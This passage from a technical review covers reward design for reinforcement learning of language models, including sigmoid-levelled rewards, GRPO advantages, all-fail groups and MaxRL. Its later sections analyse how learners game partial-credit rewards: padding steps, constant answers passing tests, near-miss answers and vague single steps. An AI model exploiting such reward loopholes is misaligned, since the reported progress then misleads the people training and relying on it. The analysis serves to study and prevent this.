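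The poor result for the log-sigmoid seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, but the comparison doesn't isolate the shape of the curve. The log-sigmoid used the 85th percentile as its reference and the sigmoid used ordinary answers, so the log-sigmoid kept rewarding higher scores. Wang and colleagues also tried many strengths of KL penalty, while this comparison used a single weak one. The log-sigmoid's lack of a lower limit may also matter, since Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards of either sign make the critic harder to train. Their theorem offers little support because it limits the variance of the return to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is here the discount factor, and at the value they used, 0.999, that limit is a million. Their training curves are better evidence, since the critic's error was smaller and steadier with the sigmoid.

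They also checked directly where the reward model stops being reliable. Its predicted probability that a response beats the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, and above that the relationship weakened. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a centred score of only 1.4, where the sigmoid still has nearly two-thirds of its maximum slope, so it still rewards gains some way into the unreliable region.

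On a second dataset, the sigmoid's benefit varied with the model being trained and the training method. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero with the raw score, while training stayed stable with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward. Under GRPO, which has no critic, Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent with the raw score and ended near 62 per cent with the sigmoid. Because the effect was smaller under GRPO, Fu and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit comes from a steadier critic.

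GRPO's rescaling probably contributes. Suppose five answers have centred scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. After the sigmoid they all lie between 0.98 and 1, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which spreads them out again into advantages of about −1.9, −0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The gap between the best two answers is only 0.09, compared with 0.71 for raw scores. But the group as a whole still affects the learner as strongly as ever, even though every answer in it is in the range where the reward was supposed to level off.

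The sigmoid did little to raise the win rate of the best version saved during training. Its main benefit was that the win rate held up during a second pass of training, while it declined with the min-max method.

### Errors at the top

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also supports the idea that high scores are the least trustworthy. Its theoretical analysis traces over-optimisation to reward models that can't reliably tell excellent answers from merely great ones. The paper proposes making the top scores more accurate by writing rubrics that distinguish among great and diverse answers. If this works, there is less reason to level off the reward, and the learner can keep the gains that a flat reward would give up.

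*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), by contrast, derives a hard threshold as the optimal reward in its model of the problem. In practice, a small error near the threshold can flip the reward, and many different answers receive the same reward, so the paper also proposes a sigmoid as a smoother alternative. If all of a learner's answers fall below a hard threshold, they get the same reward, which gives the learner no signal about which are better.

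### The cost in speed

Levelling off shrinks the differences between rewards, which lowers the reward variance. A theorem by Razin and colleagues shows that this variance limits the speed of learning. *MMR1* (2025) proves a related lower bound, in which the expected improvement per step is at least proportional to the variance.

If all the learner's answers have centred scores close to 4, the shallow slopes of the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid shrink the differences between those scores about 57-fold and the variance about 3,200-fold, which raises Razin and colleagues' lower limit on training time about 15-fold. This may be acceptable for high scores, because the reward model's preferences there are unreliable. Close to −4, where the learner still has almost everything to learn, the sigmoid shrinks the variance just as much, while the log-sigmoid keeps about 96 per cent of it.

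Razin and colleagues used one strong reward model as the ground truth and trained a learner of 2.8 billion parameters on various proxies for it. One proxy ranked answers exactly as the ground truth did but gave them scores that were closer together, which cut the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. The learner improved much more slowly with this proxy than with proxies that ranked only about two-thirds of its answer pairs correctly but had variances above 0.6. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect proxy even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

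Across the reward models in this experiment, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass. Accuracy on the learner's own answers had a correlation of −0.28, partly because the set included the squeezed reward. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy still mattered later, when the true reward stopped rising sooner under imperfect proxies and sometimes fell.

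These results are consistent with making the reward steep early in training and flat later, as is one of Fu and colleagues' tests. They shifted a steep sigmoid to the right, so that it was almost flat where the learner started, and the learner improved more slowly and hacked the reward later in training. Centring the reward on the learner's own starting answers avoids the slow start. Centring it on a much stronger model's answers would bring back the slow start with the sigmoid, but not with the log-sigmoid.

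Fu and colleagues try to reduce variance in the reward, while Razin and colleagues want to keep it. Much of this apparent conflict disappears once variance between prompts is separated from variance between answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the learner writes, which makes the critic's task harder without helping the learner choose between answers. Subtracting a reference score for each prompt can remove much of this variation while leaving the differences between answers to the same prompt intact. The trade-off comes from the sigmoid, which then shrinks those differences as well. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues report how much of the variance between answers their rewards preserve, and Razin and colleagues did not test whether their squeezed reward delays hacking. An experiment that varied the levelling-off point and measured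 both the preserved variance and the delay in hacking would settle more than the present results can.

The best point will differ between learners. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with the same four public reward models, the most effective reward model changed from one learner to another. Benchmark tests can also mislead. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted success much less well than accuracy on the training prompts. A stronger learner may surpass a reference on most prompts from the start even if that reference is ambitious for a weak learner, and any learner that improves will eventually surpass a fixed reference. Fu and colleagues suggest ending training around the point where the sigmoid reward begins to level off, because the win rate was still high there in their experiments.

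## What can be done when every sampled answer fails?

A reward model gives almost every answer a different score, but in mathematics and programming the overseer is usually a verifier that only marks answers right or wrong. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, compares the learner's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. It avoids learned reward models because learners tend to game them. To make the comparison reliable, it uses 17,000 problems whose answers are all whole numbers. Where an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model reworded the question so that the answer became a + b + c.

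### GRPO with two rewards

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores them against one another. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1, a rejected one earns 0, and the verifier accepts a share q of the group. The mean reward is then q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). Ignoring the tiny constant δ, GRPO's formula gives these advantages:

accepted answer: √((1 − q)/q)

rejected answer: −√(q/(1 − q))

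If the verifier accepts one answer out of 16, that answer has an advantage of 3.87 and the other 15 each have −0.26. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. It also limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability, typically to 20 per cent, and usually adds a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Applying an increasing function, such as a sigmoid or logarithm, to a two-valued reward does not change the advantages in GRPO. The function can only shift the two values and change the gap between them. GRPO cancels the shift by subtracting the mean and the change in gap by dividing by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1 and −1 therefore produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 999.

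When the verifier rejects every answer in a group, the advantages are all zero, as in any group with equal rewards. These all-fail groups are common on hard problems. At a pass rate of 0.02, the chance that 16 answers all fail is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72 per cent, and most of the remaining groups contain a single accepted answer. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged a GRPO run on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with groups of eight. In 58.8 per cent of the 16,882 logged steps, every answer in the group received the same reward. The share rose from 53.6 per cent early in training to 61.8 per cent late. These figures include all-correct groups as well as all-fail ones, and the rise probably comes from the all-correct groups, since *DAPO* reports that fully solved prompts become more common as training continues.

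*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined training on only 190 MATH problems, each of which a model with 1.5 billion parameters had either solved in all of 512 attempts or failed in all of them. The advantage vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. The penalty can't help the model learn to solve anything, because its gradient is zero while the model still matches the starting model, and once the model has moved, the penalty pulls it back. *DAPO* omits the penalty, so an all-fail group would contribute nothing to its updates.

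### How much each prompt counts

A designer can still choose how much weight to give the prompts that do produce an accepted answer. The table compares three rules for a group of 16. Each cell gives the advantage of an accepted answer, then that of a rejected one:

| Accepted answers | Reward minus mean | GRPO | Reward minus mean, divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | –, 0 | –, 0 | –, 0 |
| 1 | 0.94, −0.06 | 3.87, −0.26 | 15, −1 |
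| 8 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| 15 | 0.06, −0.94 | 0.26, −3.87 | 0.07, −1 |

Within each row, the ratio between the two advantages is the same under every rule. The step for that prompt therefore has the same direction under every rule, and only its length differs.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what these lengths amount to when the learner trains on many prompts. Suppose a method tries to raise the average of h(p), where p is the pass rate on a prompt and h is some increasing function. By the chain rule, the gradient for one prompt is

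∇h(p) = h′(p) ∇p

All methods of this type follow ∇p, the direction that makes acceptance more likely, and the slope h′(p) is the weight of the prompt. Three common methods correspond to three choices of h:

- REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method, multiplies each answer's ∇log π by its reward of 1 or 0. The expected result is ∇p, so h(p) = p.
- GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which for a large group is √(p(1 − p)). Since 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the slope of 2 arcsin √p, that is the function GRPO climbs.
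- Rejection sampling discards the rejected answers and trains on the accepted ones as if they were worked examples. It climbs roughly log p.

The last result follows from the definition of p as the sum of π(y | x) over all acceptable answers y. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, and ∇p is the sum of π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) over the same answers. Dividing by p turns that sum into the average of ∇log π among accepted answers, which is what rejection sampling computes. The match with log p is exact if the learner keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of accepted answers, and approximate if it makes a fixed number of attempts.

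The weights differ greatly on hard prompts:

| Method | Function it climbs | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.01 with 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 2 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 2 | 100 | 15 |

The last column applies Davis and Recht's formula for groups of limited size. At a pass rate of 0.01, about 85 per cent of groups of 16 contain no accepted answer, and the few successes can't fully compensate for these groups. With 16 samples, the weight can't exceed 16 on any prompt under rejection sampling, or about 3.9 on hard prompts under GRPO.

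Maximizing log p, where p is the probability of success, is much like training a GAN's generator with the non-saturating loss, −log D. If p is the sigmoid of an underlying score, then at p = 0.01 the slope of p with respect to that score is about 0.01, and the slope of log p is 0.99. The generator's two losses have almost the same slopes at D = 0.01. GRPO's slope is in between, at about 0.1. But a generator can compute D and its gradient for every rejected image, whereas a language model has to estimate p from samples. If every sample fails, the larger weight that log p gives to successes has no effect, because there are no successes to apply it to.

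### Maximum likelihood from successes

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes log p the explicit objective. Supervised learning usually maximises the log-probability of the right answer, and the paper applies the same principle to the probability of being accepted. Its method, MaxRL, starts from the expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. One minus that probability is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Taking gradients gives

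∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, while MaxRL keeps as many terms as it has samples. The later terms matter most for prompts the learner rarely solves, because extra attempts add little when the pass rate is already high.

MaxRL does this without estimating each term of the series separately. Suppose the verifier accepts K of N answers. REINFORCE adds up ∇log π for the accepted answers and divides by N, while MaxRL divides by K and makes no update if K is zero. The paper proves that the expected value of MaxRL's estimate is exactly the first N terms of the series. More samples only make REINFORCE's estimate less noisy, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log p.

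To reduce noise, MaxRL subtracts the average of ∇log π over all N answers, which produces the advantages in the right-hand column of the first table. When K is zero, this subtraction would leave a small push against every failed answer. On average, the push would raise p by moving probability from the failed answers to all other answers, though most of those are also wrong. For a pass rate of 0.01 and 16 samples, the paper's formulas imply that all-fail groups would make up about 85 per cent of the groups but supply less than 6 per cent of the expected step. MaxRL drops the push because training worked better without it.

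The experiments cover four settings:

- On ImageNet photographs, where exact maximum-likelihood training is possible, MaxRL came close to matching it given enough samples. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low initial pass rate.
- On a million computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze did better than RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, with 128. With 16 samples it did better than GRPO with 128.
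- On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, a model with 360 million parameters reached its peak accuracy after about 10 passes through the data with GRPO. MaxRL was slower at first, overtook it at about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.
- On about 50,000 harder mathematics problems, with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on all four benchmarks.

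In the last setting, MaxRL's advantage was clearer when the model had many attempts. Its pass@k was higher than both the original model's and the GRPO-trained model's in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, it was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO. During training, it also produced at least one correct answer for a larger share of prompts. Putting more weight on rare successes seems to make later all-fail groups less common.

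The models in these tests trained only on fresh answers. Many GRPO systems instead make several updates on each batch, and then the limit on how far a token's probability can move also restricts how much the model can learn from a rare success. Multiplying the advantage by ten doesn't change this limit. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.01, which a 20 per cent limit allows to rise only to 0.012, and raises the upper limit to 28 per cent for this reason.

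### Is any weighting better?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function of p to p itself. With a single prompt, maximizing any increasing function of p is the same problem as maximizing p. With many prompts, a sufficiently flexible learner can reach p = 1 on all of them, which is the best result under every such function. They compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard classification losses, neither of which is best on every task. But they accept that the function may affect how training proceeds, and that its practical effect is hard to predict.

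The choice matters when a learner can't do well on every prompt. Suppose it can reach a pass rate p of 0.5 on both of two prompts, or 0.98 on one and 0.1 on the other. The average of p is higher for the uneven result (0.54 against 0.50), and so is GRPO's function. The average of log p is higher for the even one (−0.69 against −1.16). Which result is better depends on how people will use the model. With one attempt per prompt, the uneven learner solves more on average. With 16 attempts and a reliable way to check them, the even learner solves nearly everything, while the uneven one still fails the harder prompt about one time in five.

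This fits MaxRL's results, where the most consistent gains were in pass@k. On mazes and school mathematics, MaxRL also improved single-attempt accuracy, so the weighting evidently affected how well training went. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also gives extra weight to prompts with low success rates, and finds that this mainly helps from-scratch training. That agrees with Davis and Recht's view that the best choice depends on the task.

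Other evidence argues against emphasising hard prompts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used GRPO to train models on only the MATH problems they had failed in all eight attempts. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 31.9 per cent on five benchmarks, compared with 30.9 before training and 37.6 after training on the full set. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 11.2 points lower than with the full set. Training on only the easy and medium problems gave the best results. One reason was that some of the rare accepted answers to hard problems had reached the right number by a shortcut, and a verifier that checks only the final number counts these as successes. These runs show that a rare success isn't always a good example to learn from, but they don't refute MaxRL, which gives hard problems more weight within a mixed set, because they tested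 GRPO on hard problems alone.

### Sampling again

If every sampled answer fails, the learner can sample more. *DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which draws 16 answers to each prompt, discards prompts whose answers all succeed or all fail, and continues with new prompts until the batch is full. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.02, this method would sample about 3.6 groups of 16, or 58 answers, for each prompt it kept.

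*DAPO* starts with a GRPO system that scored 30 per cent on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and adds several changes, ending with dynamic sampling. The earlier changes raised the score to 42 per cent, and dynamic sampling raised it to 50, the largest single increase. Because the changes were cumulative, the gain from each might have been different in another order. *DAPO* also reports that training with dynamic sampling reached the same performance sooner, despite the extra sampling.

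This procedure steadies the gradient by keeping discarded prompts from taking up space in the batch, but it adds no information about those prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that when every prompt gets the same number of samples, the hardest ones are nearly always discarded, and training concentrates on problems of middling difficulty. It gives harder prompts more attempts instead. At a pass rate of 0.02, raising the number of attempts from 16 to 64 raises the chance of at least one success from 28 to 73 per cent. Unlike discarding prompts, this adds information about correctness, because the verifier judges each extra attempt.

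The evidence on filtering is mixed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which the model did worse with dynamic sampling than without it, despite using more compute. The paper suggests that the procedure may remove the correct answers to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. That doesn't match the rule in *DAPO*, which keeps or drops whole groups, so the cause remains unclear. *Prompt replay* (2026) avoids many uninformative groups by returning to prompts that recently produced both successes and failures. In its test, accuracy rose faster than in ordinary training but eventually levelled off at about the same point.

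Designers can also change how the learner samples. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses each prompt's history to adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how readily the model chooses less likely tokens. This is meant to make a prompt's answers vary again once they all start receiving the same verdict. As with extra attempts, the verifier still determines which answers count as correct. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) combines resampling with reweighting, using dynamic sampling to find rare correct answers and then increasing their advantage.

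The number of attempts needed grows quickly as success becomes rarer. A 95 per cent chance of at least one success takes about 150 attempts at a pass rate of 0.02 and about 3,000 at 0.001. If the pass rate is zero, no number of attempts is enough, and the designer has to add outside help, such as an easier problem or a teacher's answer.

### Signals from the learner's own uncertainty

Other methods keep the failed answers and look for differences among their tokens. One candidate signal is token entropy, which measures how evenly the learner spread probability across the possible next tokens. It is zero when one token had all the probability and high when several tokens had similar probabilities. Computing it requires no new samples or second model.

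*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-ZVP, a method that rewards every answer in an all-correct group and penalises every answer in an all-fail group. The size of the reward or penalty depends on each token's entropy. Tokens the learner was uncertain about get a larger reward in a correct answer and a milder penalty in a failed one. The paper reports accuracy improvements over GRPO of up to 8.61 points across six mathematics benchmarks, and better results than methods that discard groups whose answers all pass or all fail.

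RL-ZVP adds no information about correctness beyond the verifier's finding that every answer is wrong, because entropy depends only on the learner's own probabilities. A mistaken step and a correct step with the same entropy receive the same penalty. The method can still help if entropy is related to correctness, or if penalizing uncertain tokens less keeps the learner from settling too early on one way of answering.

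Tests by other researchers have found smaller benefits. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to a GRPO system for two small models. On language tasks, one model averaged 29.0 with RL-ZVP and 28.7 without it, and the other averaged 47.5 and 47.4. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained models only on groups with zero advantage and compared RL-ZVP with a signal designed to estimate the probability that each token is correct, which did 3.2 per cent better on average. These groups could be all-correct or all-fail, so the comparison doesn't isolate learning from failure, but it suggests that tying the signal more closely to correctness is useful.

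In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely the learner was to successfully complete each of 600 unfinished solutions to hard problems. Within a problem, the correlation between this probability and the average entropy so far was −0.229, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Average entropy was still the best of the 21 measures they tried. The learner was slightly more likely to succeed from openings it had written more confidently, whereas RL-ZVP penalises uncertain tokens least. The *ExTra* result concerns whole openings and RL-ZVP concerns single tokens, but together they show that entropy has no simple interpretation as a measure of quality.

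When every answer in a group fails, Hu and colleagues' method takes a low-entropy opening from one of them, has the learner continue from it in a later batch, and submits the completed answer to the verifier. It trains the learner only on the continuation. The average pass rate over all possible openings equals the original pass rate, so unless every opening is equally good, some have a higher pass rate than starting again. A poor choice of opening wastes samples, but it doesn't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded, because the reward still depends on the verifier.

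On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, these restarts alone raised single-attempt accuracy by 0.9 points over GRPO but lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points. Repeatedly continuing from similar openings can narrow the range of solutions. The full method, which also rewards correct answers that differ from earlier ones, raised single-attempt accuracy by 4.9 points and pass@16 by 6.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding variety among correct answers, and restarts helped mainly when combined with that reward.

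Yu and colleagues' EP-GRPO uses another signal from within the learner. For each token it computes

s = λ[log π(token) − log π_ref(token)]

where π_ref is the starting model and λ is a constant. The value is positive if training has made the token more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. In a mixed group, the answer's advantage determines whether the method encourages or discourages this change. In an all-fail group, the low reward itself makes the sign negative, so before further adjustment the method pushes down tokens that the learner has come to favour and pushes up those it has moved away from. It then compares each value with those of other tokens at a similar stage in their answers. It measures stages by cumulative entropy, on the assumption that much of the progress in an answer occurs where the learner is undecided.

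The raw reward's only information about correctness is that the answer failed, and the rest of the signal reflects how the learner has changed. In an all-fail group, the effect resembles a stronger KL penalty, because both push against tokens whose probability has risen since the start. At the first step, the learner is identical to the starting model, so s is zero for every token. A learner that has failed on everything from the start therefore gets no signal from this method either, unless something else changes it first.

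Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 8,000 problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.14 |
| GRPO with 10 samples per prompt instead of 8 | 19.13 |
| EP-GRPO without its rule for uniform groups | 20.50 |
| Full EP-GRPO | 22.93 |

The rule for uniform groups added 2.4 points to the otherwise complete method. Without the entropy weighting, it raised the score by only about 1 point, from 19.99 to 20.94. All runs used a single random seed, and the rule also applies to all-correct groups, so we can't tell from these figures how much the model learned from its failures.

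Another of their measurements suggests that failed answers contain a lot to learn from. They had a separate language model divide answers to 500 MATH problems into steps and judge each step without seeing whether the final answer was right. It judged 51.5 per cent of the steps in the incorrect answers to be correct. Neither entropy nor the change since the start of training identifies those steps reliably, so finding them requires an overseer that checks the steps themselves.

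## Does paying for partial progress invite gaming?

To tell failed answers apart, a designer can have an overseer mark their steps. Options that take less work include rewarding the required format, each test a program passes, a number close to the right one, or an answer unlike the others in its group. All of these methods score some failures above others, so by Skalse and colleagues' theorem they all leave some room for gaming. How much gaming to expect depends on how easily the learner can earn the bonus without getting closer to a right answer, and on how strongly the training method responds to the bonus.

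### Why a small bonus is not small

Designers usually keep a bonus small so that it can't compete with the reward for a correct answer. This doesn't work in GRPO when every answer in a group fails, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the verifier rejects all 16 answers to a prompt, and four of them earn 0.1 for good formatting. The mean reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so each of the four gets an advantage of 0.075/0.0433, or about 1.73. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantage, because the numerator and denominator would both shrink by a factor of 100. Four correct answers in a group of 16 would also get 1.73, so the model is trained towards good formatting as strongly as it would be towards correctness.

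The size of the bonus matters again as soon as one answer succeeds. The table gives the advantages when a correct answer earns 1:

| Group of 16 answers | Bonus | Correct | Format only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 correct, 4 format only | 0.1 | – | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 correct, 4 format only | 0.001 | – | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 4 format only | 0.1 | 3.81 | 0.05 | −0.37 |
| 1 correct, 4 format only | 0.5 | 2.71 | 1.04 | −0.63 |

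When a group contains one success, a bonus of 0.1 has almost no effect on the answers that earn it. But most groups on hard prompts contain no success, so the bonus is rarely limited in this way there. A method that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the bonus in proportion even in these groups. It gives the four formatted answers 0.075 each, compared with 0.94 for a single correct answer in 16.

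Training also stops pushing the learner toward the bonus once every answer earns it in full. When all 16 answers have good formatting, their rewards are equal and the signal is flat again. If the bonus had no upper limit, training could keep pushing the learner to increase it.

### Format credit on hard problems

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, analyse a common scheme that pays α for a correct answer, β for a wrong answer in the required format, and γ for anything else. They assume that every correct answer has the required format. If p is the probability of a correct answer and f the probability of a well-formatted one, the expected reward is

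γ + (β − γ)f + (α − β)p

The learner can therefore raise its reward through either f or p. Zhou and colleagues split the gradient for the learner's reasoning, the text it writes before its final answer, in the same way. The pull towards reasoning that leads to correct answers has weight (α − β)p, and the pull towards reasoning that leads to well-formatted answers has weight (β − γ)f. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and γ = 0, two prompts might compare as follows:

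| Prompt | p | f | Weight on correctness | Weight on format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| Easier | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Format has more than five times the weight of correctness on the hard prompt, but a fifth of the weight of correctness on the easier prompt. Zhou and colleagues conclude that learners will tend to hack this reward on problems that are hard to solve but easy to format.

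They also argue that making the reward for a wrong but well-formatted answer negative would not help, because only the differences between the three rewards affect training. If β is −0.9 and γ is −1, a wrong answer still gets 0.1 more for good formatting. Their derivation covers the plain expected reward, and GRPO's rescaling further strengthens the incentive to format well in all-fail groups.

Format credit is one of the less risky bonuses. A verifier can't accept a final answer it can't find, so a learner has to get the format right anyway. But the learner could earn the credit by reasoning less, for instance by stopping early so that it never runs out of space before stating an answer.

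### Tests passed and near misses

Credit per test is closer to the real goal, because the designer wants a program that passes every test. But a program can pass some tests without being close to passing the rest. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime, and seven of the ten tests use numbers that aren't. A program that always answers "no" scores 0.7, while a serious attempt that crashes because of one typo scores 0. Under GRPO, the learner then moves towards the program that always answers "no". The designer could instead give credit only for passing both tests in a pair, one with a prime and one with a non-prime, so that no constant answer scores above 0.

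Yang and colleagues mention another form of partial credit for code, which compares a program's structure with that of a reference solution. This could reward the crashing program, but it would also favour the reference's method over other correct methods.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, built a much more careful partial reward for a single competition problem. The learner has to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions lie on two lines, with 67 pairs on one and 51 on the other. Both lines pass through (0, 0), so the answer is 117, and a learner that counts this pair twice gets 118. The reward works like this:

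- The answer 117 earns 1, and the near miss 118 earns 0.6.
- For any other answer, a language model with 32 billion parameters checks for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 in order.
- An answer that goes round in circles without reaching 117 loses 0.3, and one that doesn't put its result in the required box loses 0.5. The total can't fall below zero.

Clay and colleagues gave later milestones larger rewards because they worried that equal rewards would let the learner settle for the first few steps. The first three milestones earn only 0.2, and the penalty for looping is enough to cancel that.

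A model with 7 billion parameters solved the problem in 3.9 per cent of attempts before training, 10.2 per cent after training with an all-or-nothing reward, and 92.2 per cent after training with the partial reward. This is strong evidence that accurate partial credit can lead a model to full solutions it rarely finds on its own. However, the conditions were close to ideal, because the designers knew the answer, the main steps and the most likely mistake, and wrote the reward for that one problem.

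Clay and colleagues also suppressed the correct answer in a version of the model and then trained it. It never reached 117 under either reward, but its partial reward climbed to about 0.6. They take this as a sign that the model was relearning the intermediate steps. That may be right, but the answer 118 also earns exactly 0.6, whatever reasoning comes before it, so a model that had only learned to write 118 would produce the same average. A near-miss bonus that depends only on the final number is easy to game. Requiring some of the milestones as well would make it harder.

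The loop penalty mainly guards against errors the judge might make when steps are repeated. Clay and colleagues say learners often try to earn extra partial credit by repeating early steps, but their formula counts each milestone only once, so repetition earns nothing extra if the judge is accurate. They have no run without the penalties, so their results don't show how much gaming the penalties prevented.

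In a simpler experiment, models had to reproduce a film quotation exactly. The partial reward was based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This reward helped most when success was rare but possible. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, which at first produced the quotation about 0.5 per cent of the time, reached 48.8 per cent with edit distance and 10 per cent with an exact-match reward. Edit distance did worse than exact matching for a version that was already fairly good at producing the quotation, probably because a near-copy received almost as much reward as an exact one. An 8-billion-parameter model that had never produced the quotation stayed at zero under both rewards.

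### Process rewards and the padding exploit

Few problems come with hand-written milestones. A more general substitute is a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of an answer, typically between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues describe two sources of training labels. People can label the steps, which is expensive, or a program can sample many continuations from a step and count how many reach the right answer. These automatic labels are often worse than human ones.

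The designer then has to combine the step scores, and the obvious choice, adding them up, pays for length. Compare four answers:

| Way of combining scores | Sound, 5 steps at 0.9 | Sound, 20 steps at 0.9 | Wrong, 19 steps at 0.8 and one at 0.1 | Wrong, 1 vague step at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 18 | 15.3 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
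| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

When the step scores are summed, the wrong 20-step answer earns more than three times as much as the sound 5-step one. The process reward model correctly gave the faulty step a low score of 0.1, but the learner offsets that score by adding harmless steps, such as restating the question or checking simple arithmetic. As with GAIL's survival bonus, every extra step adds reward.

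Averaging step scores removes the gain from length alone, but padding can still dilute a bad step. Taking the minimum prevents both problems, because adding a step can never raise the lowest score. PURE, a 2025 method, assigns credit this way. This suits mathematics, where one false step is usually enough to ruin a proof.

But the last column of the table shows a new way to game the score. If extra steps can only lower the score, the learner does best by writing a few steps that are each hard to fault. A single vague remark scores higher than a full solution under every rule except the sum.

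The minimum also discards information. Two failed answers whose worst steps score 0.1 get the same reward, even if one has a single slip near the end and the other is wrong throughout. If the process reward model wrongly gives one sound step a low score, the whole answer gets a low reward. The product of the step scores has this weakness too, and it also penalises sound solutions for being long.

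### Letting the verifier decide when steps count

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the process reward model's step scores only when the verifier rejects every answer in a group. Each step then gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the answer, and the method rescales these credits within the group as GRPO does. If a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, the method is ordinary GRPO. If every answer is correct, the learner gets no update.

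They trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. For the smaller model, the plain averages of their results are:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Verifier only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Product of step scores, no gate | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, gated | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without credit for later steps | 25.3 |
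| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The gate accounts for most of the benefit. Adding it to the crude product raised accuracy by nearly 17 points, and replacing the gated product with VeriGate's more elaborate credit added about one more. Agrawal and colleagues tried adding the verifier's reward to every step score on every prompt, in various proportions, and found no consistent improvement.

Their headline gain of about 20 per cent is the average of the relative gains on six benchmarks, and much of it comes from one, where accuracy rose from 15.1 to 27.7 per cent. In percentage points, the smaller model gained 3.0 over GRPO and 1.2 over a variant of GRPO that also uses only the verifier. The larger model gained 1.6 over GRPO, and even the ungated product lowered its accuracy by only about one point. The gate clearly prevents harm in the smaller model, but there is weaker evidence that step scores, once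 gated, add much beyond a good verifier-only method.

### The run where process reward rose and correctness did not

To look for gaming, Agrawal and colleagues trained on problems that the smaller model still failed every time after one pass of GRPO training, including 2,969 from MATH. When they trained the learner to maximise the product of its step scores, the process reward rose quickly while the verifier's reward stayed nearly flat.

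The flat line alone proves little, because correctness stayed near zero on these problems for GRPO and VeriGate as well. The better evidence comes from a second process reward model, Math-Shepherd, which took no part in the training:

| Training | Score from the process reward model used in training | Score from Math-Shepherd | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
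| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 0.016 |

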